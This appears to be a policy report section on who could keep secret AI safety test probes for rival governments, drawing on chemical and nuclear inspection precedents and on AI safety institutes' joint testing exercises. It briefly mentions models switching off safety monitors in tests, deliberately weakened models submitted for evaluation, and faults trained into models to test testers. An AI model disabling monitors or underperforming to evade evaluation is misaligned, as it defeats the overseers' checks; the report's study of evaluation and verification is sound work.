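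Blind analysis can establish what a particle is without explaining how it got there. In 2003 the IAEA found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared any. Iran said the traces had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad. The agency then compared them with samples from Pakistani equipment, and in 2005 it reported that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the contamination. The laboratories' measurements were correct, but they did not prove that Iran was making bomb material. A failed probe can need similar follow-up. If a model switches off a safety monitor during a test, the cause might be a dangerous tendency, a badly worded instruction or a fault in the test software.

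Governments have disputed the impartiality of both agencies, but the procedures at least narrow the grounds for dispute. A state that rejects a result has to say whether it objects to the collection, custody, measurement or interpretation.

### What a custodian of probes would hold

This account of how a treaty body would hold AI probes is inferred from these precedents. The custodian would need the probe bank with its scoring rules, a record of which probes went into each test, and the model's full responses. It would also need to know exactly which model the institutes had tested. A developer can give the custodian a commitment, a short code computed from the model's file, which can later be used to prove that nobody swapped or changed the file.

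The way a chemical sample is divided into eight portions suggests who should hold copies of the model and the test record. The tested state could keep the model and a sealed record of the test. It could not open the record alone, because the record contains the probes, but a second copy in joint custody would stop the custodian from secretly altering its own. Copies are easier to manage than chemicals in that a model's file does not decay. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) warned that some chemicals in storage may break down within weeks or months. However, a model offered to the public through a company's website may change at any time, so the custodian would have to freeze the version first.

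Access to the bank could follow the rule for the OPCW's sample archive, where nobody enters alone. If the bank is digital, two officials from different countries would each hold half of the key. People who write probes would not see other people's probes, and people who score responses would not choose the test. Konopski and colleagues describe a similar separation at the OPCW's laboratory in 2000, when a senior chemist stayed out of the analysis of samples after watching another laboratory prepare them.

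States would want a say in who the staff are. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can refuse a proposed inspector, but once it has notice of an inspection it cannot remove anyone on the team. The same rule would let state B exclude an official it suspected of working for state A's intelligence service, but would not let it delay a test by objecting to staff.

Software could choose the probes at random, which would rule out biased selection. According to the U.S. Code, the OPCW already selects some chemical plants for inspection at random under the chemical treaty, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site.

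The custodian might also limit what the institutes learn about the model. Inspectors at an American chemical plant use software that compares the results with a library and displays only the chemicals they are looking for, which protects trade secrets. An AI test could likewise report the scores on agreed probes without revealing how the model solved them. But the restricted mode can prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample, and an institute that sees only scores would similarly struggle to notice that a model had failed because of broken software.

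### Testing the testers

A custodian could use something like a proficiency test to decide which AI safety institutes may run its probes. One institute would take an open-weight model and train known faults into it. The altered model might switch off a safety monitor in 30 per cent of staged office tasks, and help with one chemical on an agreed list while refusing to help with nine others. The candidate institutes would test the model without knowing the faults, and another institute would mark their coded reports. A candidate would lose marks for missing a fault and fail for reporting one that the model lacked. The custodian could then require three good results in a row before giving an institute real probes.

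A test like this should reveal faulty set-ups. The Japanese institute that tested GLM-5.3 noticed its error because the first score was so odd. With a model of known ability, the organisers would notice a much smaller error. They could not be quite as sure as chemists are of what their test sample contains, since training one fault into a model may create others. The OPCW has a category for a milder version of this problem, "non-scoring" chemicals, which under the 1998 rules covers impurities and breakdown products of what the preparers added. These chemicals earn no marks but don't count as false positives. Participants in the 58th test reported five of them.

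Once institutes had qualified, the custodian could plant control probes in every real test. A simple task, such as opening a file and copying a number from it, would show whether the model's tools worked. Harmless requests with harmless answers could serve as blanks, which an honest scorer should almost never mark as unsafe. The custodian could also include a few prepared answers that are plainly dangerous, to check whether the scorer is too lenient.

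Suppose an honest institute wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless answers as unsafe, and a biased one marks 5 per cent. If the custodian plants 60 harmless answers in a test and questions any institute that gets three or more wrong, it will catch the biased institute in about 58 per cent of tests and wrongly question the honest one in about 2 per cent. If it pools three tests and allows up to five mistakes in 180 answers, it will catch the biased institute almost 90 per cent of the time and wrongly question the honest one about 1 per cent of the time. A few planted answers in a single test therefore prove little unless the custodian can combine them with results from other tests.

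These figures assume that the scorer cannot recognise the planted answers. In 2003 the OPCW made its controls and blanks look the same as the real sample. Language models' answers are harder to disguise because they have recognisable styles and sometimes name the developer. The custodian could take the planted answers from the tested model's own earlier output, or use software to remove obvious clues. The controls also have to cover the same subjects as the probes, because a scorer who slants only the scores on a territorial dispute would pass every control on other subjects.

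The OPCW's experience suggests that testers should not know when they are being tested. Its proficiency tests labelled each sample and each blank, while real samples arrive in three unmarked containers. In 2003 the OPCW recommended that the tests copy the real arrangement, and *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a later report from Lawrence Livermore, describes a trial of this approach.

### Where the analogy with chemistry fails

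Whether a soil sample contains sarin does not depend on which country tests it. The preparers of a proficiency test also know what they put in each sample, so they can recognise a false positive. "Unsafe behaviour" has to be judged against a standard, and states may hold different ones. If a model repeats its government's position on a disputed border, two honest institutes may agree on every word of the answer and still disagree about whether the model failed. Sending the answer to more laboratories or improving the seal on its container would not resolve that disagreement.

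In chemistry, too, agreement had to come before laboratory testing. Governments first listed the chemicals relevant to the treaty, and the OPCW then had to settle many smaller questions of interpretation. The 1998 marking rules specify, for example, that two common variants of one instrument do not count as two independent methods. They also specify which molecule a laboratory means when it writes "propyl" without further detail. Scoring a conversation will require even more detailed rules than identifying a molecule does.

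Some AI probes, like chemical analyses, give clear results that an institute can check by repeating the test. A program meant to break into a test computer, for example, either works or fails. States could agree on a short list of such observable results, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals, and leave persuasion, disinformation and political bias for later. The custodian would then miss any harmful behaviour not on the list. The OPCW has the same problem, because its reference library may not contain the chemical that a plant is making.

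Models also behave less consistently than chemicals. Eight portions of a well-mixed liquid are practically identical, but a model can pass a probe on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a model fails 12 per cent of the probes in the bank, and two institutes each test it on 100 probes drawn at random. By chance alone, their failure counts will differ by five or more about a third of the time. The rules would have to set how large a gap between two reports requires an explanation.

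A laboratory that takes a proficiency test wants to show everything it can do, but a state whose model is being tested for hacking ability may prefer it to do badly and could submit a weakened version. No grading rule prevents that, so the custodian would need a way to check that the model under test is the one the state uses.

### Samples that may not leave the country

The United States accepted the chemical treaty on terms that would cause difficulties for an AI custodian. The U.S. Senate (1997) approved ratification subject to conditions that bind the President. Condition 18, which Congress also wrote into law in 1998, prohibits sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States to laboratories abroad for analysis. According to Lawrence Livermore, the purpose was to protect American chemical manufacturers' proprietary information.

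The United States can still meet the treaty's two-laboratory requirement because it has two designated laboratories, Livermore and the Army's laboratory in Maryland. Both belong to the government being inspected. If every country copied the condition, most could not meet the requirement, because only China, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two designated laboratories in good standing as of March 2026.

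A government that will not let a vial of industrial chemicals leave the country is unlikely to send the weights of its best AI model abroad, since they are worth far more and a thief could copy them without trace. The probes would have to go to the model instead. If the tested state's own institutes then ran them, the verifying state would have to trust its rival's staff to keep the probes secret and report the results honestly.

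The treaty's rules on equipment suggest a way round this. Inspectors may bring approved instruments, which the OPCW keeps in its custody and protects against tampering, and the inspected state may check them at the border. An AI custodian could similarly send its own staff with a locked computer that holds the probes. However, the host would want to inspect the computer at the border, while the custodian would want to keep the probes hidden. This problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, because any institute can test them on its own premises.

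The 1998 law also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. A similar exemption in an AI treaty could exclude the models that most worry other states.

### Proposals for an AI agency

Calls for an international AI agency have tended to cite the IAEA without describing how it handles samples. In May 2023 the OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most powerful systems, able to inspect them, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. The following month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

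Researchers have worked out the institutions in more detail. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would set international standards for advanced AI and could monitor whether states follow them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each government regulated its AI developers to an agreed standard, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed. This resembles proficiency testing in that the international body would examine the national examiners and leave most of the testing to them. This arrangement would also suit governments that refuse to let their models leave the country. Neither proposal specifies who would write a bank of secret probes, who could open it, or what the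 tested state could see after a bad result.

Even with a treaty, an agency would need years to build trusted tests. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016. After seven exercises and a first trial, it completed a second trial, on the poison ricin, in March 2026, according to OPCW (2026). Participation is still voluntary, and the results do not yet count towards a laboratory's designation. An AI custodian would also have to qualify institutes while the models and their abilities changed every few months, a problem the OPCW did not have with ricin.

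## Custody by institute networks, third countries and joint agencies

A new treaty organisation would take years to negotiate, and qualifying its testers would take more years. Governments that want to move faster could give the probe bank to an existing body, or to one that two of them could set up alone. The most likely candidates are the network that links AI safety institutes, a third country such as Singapore, an agency that the two rivals run together, and a private non-profit. None is known to hold secret probes for rival states.

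### Three joint tests by the institutes

The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they met in San Diego, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count three published joint testing exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the last from July 2025. The institutes used mostly public probes in these exercises because they wanted to learn how to test models together rather than judge anyone's product.

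In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same questions. The model scored 96.4 per cent on school mathematics problems when the American institute ran the test, but 89.9 per cent when Singapore's did. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They found that their software extracted final answers differently and set different limits on response length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

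On a reading test in the same exercise, the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. Debugging could not remove this gap because nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. On a test of hacking ability, the same extra effort would make a model look more dangerous, so state B would want the rules to specify how much effort testers may put in.

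The institutes were able to settle their differences by sharing transcripts because the probes were public. Transcripts of a secret test would reveal the probes, so a custodian would have to compare the logs itself or let every institute involved read the probes. In either case, it would need engineers as well as a safe place to keep the probes.

The second exercise, in February 2025, showed how much results depend on the scorer. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models on probes about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks in ten languages. A third model scored the answers, and staff from the participating institutes then scored them again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and automated scores disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in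 Mandarin. On one set of 400 Japanese probes, the human annotators found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, but the automated scorer had passed 40 of them. The most common cause of disagreement across languages was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details.

The human scorers also disagreed with each other. When two similar answers described ways to disable copyright protection, the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to act on and the English one did not. Canada's institute, which scored the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found a probe about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* even though its Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, which leaves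 less than a fifth for differences between scorers. These scorers were officials of friendly governments, and they disagreed about copyright. Annotators from rival states would probably disagree more often, and about more serious matters.

The annotators also knew which model had written each answer and how it had been scored automatically. Japan's institute suggested hiding both, much as the OPCW hides laboratories' names from its markers. In the third exercise, annotators could still consult the automated verdicts.

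That exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public sets of hacking tasks from an agreed baseline, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit, for instance, produced almost no extra successes. The choice of task set mattered most, which suggests that once testers agree on a set-up, they will argue about whether the probes are fair.

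The institutes also found faulty probes when they read the transcripts. The instructions for one task referred to encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, a model tried to download a file that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. A search for error messages found signs of trouble with the test machine in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. These problems do not fully explain all of those failures, since a stronger model could probably have worked around them.

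These faults were in a benchmark that anyone could read. A secret bank has far fewer readers, so a custodian should expect some of its probes to be broken, and someone would have to read the transcripts after every test. Published results need checking too. Seah and colleagues write that a more random setting hurt model E but not model F, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, says it hurt F but not E.

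### Whether the Network could be a neutral custodian

The Network has come close to custody once. In the second exercise, Britain ran an internal French benchmark of hacking tasks on a French company's model, Mistral Large, producing about 130,000 samples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) mentions this only in passing, but France had let another government handle tests that the French government had developed. The two governments are allies, and France had little reason to fear what Britain would do with the results.

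In practice, the institute leading a joint test has controlled it. Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Singapore ran the second exercise's multilingual tests on its own platform and wrote the annotation guide. Kenya wrote new fraud probes for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any exercise, though the records can't show whether they wanted to do more.

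The Network has no premises or computers of its own, so one institute would have to keep the bank, and the other members would depend on its honesty much as state B depends on state A's. The members could instead divide the bank. If each of the ten kept 100 of 1,000 probes, a leak at one institute would expose only a tenth of them. But every test that drew on the whole bank would need ten governments to cooperate, and the probes would still all be on the machine that ran the test.

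The members have also not settled how much secrecy their own standards allow. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed points, including that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable by others. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left open what testers should share when openness could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute later proposed that testers explain their aims and methods but withhold hazardous test sets. Someone would still have to keep those test sets and lend them to any government that wanted to repeat a test.

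Politics is the larger obstacle. China is not a member of the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI, the American institute, wants AI practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Most governments pursue their interests in international bodies, as China surely does at the OPCW, but China and the United States both have seats there. If the Network held the probes for a test of a Chinese model, CAISI could argue for American interests with nobody there to argue for China's.

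Britain coordinates the Network, and the United States took no part in the third exercise. This is unlikely to reassure Beijing, because most of the other members are American allies. Chinese testers could still use the Network's published methods, such as its advice on token limits, without trusting the people who wrote them.

### China's institutions and the Shanghai organisation

Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American institutions write most of the standards for products that American firms build, and that access to the strongest models follows "geopolitical camps" more than safety records. Dong also concedes that a Chinese safety pledge offers Washington little without outside verification. Dong proposes verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed", with tests that third parties run and others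 can replicate. The proposal doesn't specify who should keep the probes, and tests are hard to keep secret if anyone can replicate them.

Beijing would also need an institution to represent it. Several Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025, and it presents itself as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But it is a coalition of existing bodies, and Asia Society's remark that Beijing has not clearly empowered anyone to evaluate frontier risks seems to apply to it too.

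China has put more diplomatic effort into a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and its headquarters will be in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. By November, founding membership had risen to 38 and China had become the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

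WAICO is unlikely to hold a probe bank soon. RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. EconoTimes mentions practical partnerships and help for developing countries, but neither account includes model testing. Even if WAICO's members added testing, Washington would object to a custodian in Shanghai for much the same reasons that Beijing would object to one in the Network. WAICO may matter more for its effect on possible hosts, because a country that joins either group could look less neutral to the other's sponsor.

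### Singapore as host

Singapore has probably done more of the relevant work than any other small country. Its AI safety institute helped run the first joint exercise, ran the multilingual tests in the second and led half of the third. It also maintains Moonshot, the open-source software used to run many of the tests. Singapore has also taken part in a trial of sealed computing. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere drew up a shared list of research priorities in AI safety, known as the Singapore Consensus. Dong names Singapore among the places whose scientists should work on verification with Chinese and American colleagues.

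Singapore has also hosted governments that distrust each other. Xi Jinping met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, there in 2015, and Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un there in 2018. But custody would be harder than hosting a summit, which requires satisfying both sides for only a few days. A custodian would have to release results that one side disliked, perhaps several times a year, and keep refusing requests to look inside the test bank.

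Both powers can punish Singapore for such refusals. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs seized nine armoured vehicles that Singapore was shipping home from a military exercise in Taiwan. Beijing used the seizure to object to Singapore's military ties with Taiwan, and Singapore got the vehicles back about two months later. In April 2025 the United States put a 10 per cent tariff on Singapore's goods despite a free trade agreement and an American trade surplus. Singapore protested but did not retaliate. It also buys much of its military equipment from the United States and lets the US Navy use its Changi base.

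Singapore could probably withstand a public complaint about a test result, since giving way would ruin its reputation as a neutral host. A private request would be harder to refuse. If American intelligence officials asked to see which probes a Chinese model had failed, outsiders would not learn whether Singapore had agreed. Beijing would have to weigh that risk and Singapore's membership in a network that the United States founded. Washington might worry more about theft, since Chinese hackers would certainly want the test bank and Singapore would have to defend it against a much larger country's intelligence service.

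The choice of host also affects which probes the bank could contain. The United States would be very unlikely to send a foreign institute questions containing classified information about nuclear weapons. A bank in Singapore could hold probes about fraud, ordinary hacking or switching off safety monitors, but it would probably have to leave the most dangerous subjects to national testers.

### Mutual inspection on the Argentine-Brazilian model

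Argentina and Brazil set up checks on each other's nuclear programs without first agreeing on a neutral outsider. Under military rule, both had secretly worked on enriching uranium, and for years each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1987 and 1988 their civilian presidents visited each other's enrichment sites. In 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

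Each government appoints two of the four members of ABACC's commission. The two top posts in the secretariat go to an Argentine and a Brazilian, who swap rank every year. For each mission, ABACC borrows specialists from national bodies to serve as inspectors. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, so they come from the country with the strongest reason to find a breach.

An American-Chinese agency could copy this with two probe banks. American staff would run one on Chinese models, Chinese staff would run the other on American models, and the joint secretariat would lock both so that neither side could open them alone. This would help keep the probes secret, because the American testers would have no motive to leak them to the Chinese companies they were testing. Both sides would also have something to lose from an unfair test, as in the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic,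 but here they would have a permanent office and a shared record.

The drawback is that two banks make two different tests. If Chinese models failed 15 per cent of one bank and American models failed 8 per cent of the other, nobody could tell whether the models or the probes explained the gap. A single bank would allow the comparison, but staff from both countries would handle probes meant for their own companies' models. Separate banks would also raise a fairness problem, since the Chinese half of the secretariat could not vouch for the Americans' probes without reading them.

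ABACC's inspectors don't face this difficulty. They compare a plant's declared uranium with what they count and measure, and an operator who knows their methods still can't change the amount of uranium in a cylinder. In nuclear inspection, the sensitive secrets belong mostly to the inspected side. In 2004 Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of its centrifuges at a plant in Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the two sides agreed on a way to check the plant without one. An American company would no doubt ask to hide its model's weights in a similar way, and Chinese testers could still do their work if they saw the model's answers.

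The circumstances of ABACC's founding are less encouraging. Argentina and Brazil were already ending their rivalry, and neither had a bomb to give up. The United States and China are competing over the technology that a joint AI agency would test. American law might also be an obstacle. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China except under special conditions, and legislators could easily impose similar limits on an AI agency.

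Two equal partners can also deadlock, since neither half of the secretariat would have a casting vote if they disagreed about a failed test. And if both governments wanted good results for their companies, they might excuse each other's models. Argentina and Brazil addressed this suspicion by signing an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in December 1991, under which the IAEA inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions. Other governments would want a similar outside check on an American-Chinese agency, so the two rivals would again need to find a third party they both accept.

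### What FrontierMath shows about private custodians

A non-profit can hire testers and start work without waiting for a treaty. The US government already relies on one, since CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included private probes from the ARC Prize Foundation. But a non-profit needs funding, and the dispute over FrontierMath shows what a funder may ask for in return.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI collected from mathematicians to measure AI models' abilities. OpenAI paid for it, and its models were among those to be measured. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions except for a set of 50, for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish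 the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

The contract also barred Epoch AI from publicly disclosing OpenAI's role without OpenAI's consent. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, and got permission to disclose its role only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model, which set a record on the test. Many of the mathematicians did not know about the arrangement when they wrote their problems.

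There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained its models on FrontierMath, but the promise not to do so was a "verbal agreement", according to an Epoch AI reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had accurately reported its score, the best-known result on the test. But he said that Epoch AI, the test's custodian, could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

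Epoch AI's remedy of withholding the solutions would not work for most safety probes. A company that has a hard mathematics problem without its solution still has to solve it, but it could train on most safety probes with the request alone. The custodian would therefore have to withhold the whole text of those probes.

A non-profit that wanted to serve two governments could do better than Epoch AI did in 2024 by refusing money from anyone whose models it tests, keeping ownership of the probes and publishing its contracts. It would find it harder to escape the law of the country where it works. An American non-profit has to obey American subpoenas and export controls, and a Chinese one would be at least as exposed to its own government. Neither could hold classified material without government clearance, which would make it look less independent to the other government.

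### Which custodian both capitals might accept

The table compares the four options as of late 2026. The last two columns are estimates, since neither government has publicly judged these options.

| Custodian | Access to models | Expertise | Main source of pressure | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Good for open models; closed ones depend on companies and governments | High, but concentrated in the institutes that lead | The United States and its allies | Likely to accept | Very unlikely to accept |
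| Singapore | Good for open models; closed ones need both rivals' consent | High for its size | Trade and security ties with both powers | Possible, without classified probes | Possible, if its Network membership is no bar |
| Joint agency | Potentially the best, since each side gives access in order to get it | High in the United States; scattered among institutes in China | Deadlock, or a deal to be lenient | Unlikely for now | Perhaps more open than Washington |
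| Private non-profit | Depends on companies' goodwill | Can be high in a narrow field | Funders and the law of its home country | Likely to accept an American one | Unlikely to accept an American one |

In this comparison, the Network has the most experience but is the least likely to be accepted by both sides. A joint agency has the fairest structure but no political support. Singapore is the best option overall, though mainly because neither government has a decisive reason to refuse it.

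The governments could also combine two of these arrangements. An agency with American and Chinese staff could sit in Singapore, with Singaporean engineers running the computers and keeping a third key to the bank. If opening the bank took all three keys, Washington could not get it opened by privately asking Singapore, because China would also have to consent. But any of the three could block a test by withholding its key, so the founding agreement would need a deadline after which two keys were enough. Singapore and one rival could then open the bank together, and the agency would have to notify the other rival whenever they did.

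The United States and China could try out much of this before sharing any secrets. The institutes' first exercise needed only an open-weight model, public questions and engineers who met weekly for about two months. CAISI and a Chinese institute could do the same in Singapore with one American and one Chinese open-weight model. Their scores would almost certainly differ at first, as the American and Singaporean institutes' scores did. If they could work together to explain the differences on public probes, they would have some grounds for trying secret ones.

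## Keeping a custodian independent of its most powerful members

With three keys on the probe bank, neither the United States nor China could open it alone. Each could still influence the custodian by lending it staff, paying much of its budget, telling it which models to worry about, pushing for a sympathetic director and lobbying over what it published. Rival states have fought over all of these at the bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical weapons.

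Critics of those bodies often conflate different complaints. Some say a member used the body for its own purposes, and others say the body slanted a finding. Governments can also use an honest finding as a pretext. A custodian can do a lot about misuse by members and something about bias, but very little about how governments use a true result.

### How members gain influence

A seconded expert works for an international body while their home government keeps paying their salary. Secondment is quick and cheap, and an AI custodian might struggle to avoid it because most people who can run difficult tests work for national institutes or companies. But the expert's next promotion depends on the home government. Someone on loan from CAISI would know that the US government wanted to know which probes a Chinese model had failed, and might be back in an American office within two years.

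The most obvious way for powerful members to influence a custodian is through its funding. Many international bodies charge their members compulsory dues on an agreed scale. Under the UN's current scale, the United States owes 22 per cent of the budget and China about 20 per cent, so a custodian that copied it would get more than two-fifths of its budget from the two rivals. Governments can also refuse to pay. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after UNESCO admitted Palestine, and the agency lost 22 per cent of its budget.

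Members can steer a custodian's findings even with accurate intelligence. Suppose a model fails 2 per cent of probes in nine areas and 20 per cent in a tenth. In a test with ten probes from each area, it will fail about 4 of the 100. If state A has tried the model privately and tells the custodian about the tenth area, and the custodian draws all 100 probes from there, the model will fail about 20. The reported failure rate is then five times higher, even though every probe was marked fairly.

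Members also choose the head, and can remove one they dislike. In 2002 the United States campaigned to oust José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General. A motion against him failed in the Executive Council, where it needed the votes of two-thirds of all members. Seventeen states voted for it, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. A conference of the whole membership then dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The conference counts only votes for and against, so the motion passed although fewer than half of the states taking part had voted for it. Bustani already had a successor by the time the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organisation (ILO), which hears the OPCW's staff disputes, set the dismissal aside, according to *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case.

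Finally, someone decides what the public version of a report includes and when it comes out, and the dispute over Douma centred on that power.

### Weapons inspectors who helped American intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of what it had and often seemed to know where the inspectors would go next. In response, an UNSCOM unit began in February 1996 to listen in on the Iraqis organising the concealment, according to a January 1999 press report archived by Global Policy Forum.

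Accounts differ on who supplied the radio scanners. The archived report names the United States, while TIME reports that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US marine, persuaded Israel's Mossad to provide them. Either way, UNSCOM relied on governments to interpret its recordings. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and that couriers took the recordings by hand to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States. The recordings were of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, so they were valuable to anyone who wanted to bomb or overthrow him.

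*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. The officials denied working with UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam.

Two months later The Washington Post reported a second operation, in which American technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed and ran, so that they could intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that UNSCOM did not know about this operation, which was unrelated to its mandate. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman conceded that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had done so without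 telling UNSCOM.

The United States admitted using UNSCOM to gather intelligence. The account of the hidden antennas comes from unnamed officials, whom the government declined to contradict, and it remains an allegation that UNSCOM knowingly helped a plot against Saddam. None of this shows that UNSCOM was wrong about Iraq's weapons. But Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and UNSCOM's inspectors never returned to Iraq after leaving in December 1998.

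A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff whom governments seconded and paid, according to Blix's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000). Under the plan, UNMOVIC's staff would work for the UN under Article 100 of its Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government. Blix could accept experts paid by governments only in special circumstances. Even specialists who joined a single inspection had to complete UNMOVIC's training and sign a UN contract. UNMOVIC's money came from a small share of Iraq's oil exports, according to United Nations' *UNMOVIC*, so it did not depend on any member's dues.

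Intelligence could enter UNMOVIC only through Blix and one small office, whose head had to judge it critically and could show sensitive items only to people Blix approved. The flow had to be "one-way only". Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* connects this rule with the allegations against UNSCOM. Staff could still ask the suppliers for clarification and indicate what would interest UNMOVIC, which left a gap in the rule because a government can learn quite a lot from such questions.

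### A finding against Iran and the strikes that followed

The IAEA has most of the protections that UNSCOM lacked. It employs its own inspectors, and its members pay assessed contributions, though governments also lend it experts and give it extra money. Despite these protections, its findings about Iran became part of the argument over a war.

The agency's staff write its reports, but a board of 35 governments votes on them. On 31 May 2025 the staff sent members a damning report on Iran. A Reuters report in the Kyabram Free Press says that on 12 June the board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities amounted to non-compliance. It was the first such finding in 20 years. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that Iran called the finding a "political resolution" and immediately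 announced another enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iran early on 13 June, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

The vote cannot have caused the attack, which must have taken months to plan. The UN News (2025) report on the vote mentioned both US-Iranian talks due that weekend in Oman and rumours of an impending Israeli strike. The finding may have made the attack easier to justify. But the inspectors had said only that they could not tell whether Iran's programme was "exclusively peaceful", not that Iran had a bomb. A few days into the war, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told CNN that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

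The board has since passed at least three more resolutions against Iran (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*; ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026; The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026).

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the board decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
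| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Iran is not complying with its nuclear obligations |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Iran must comply fully and give information about its enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Iran must account for all its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | The agency should report Iran to the UN Security Council |

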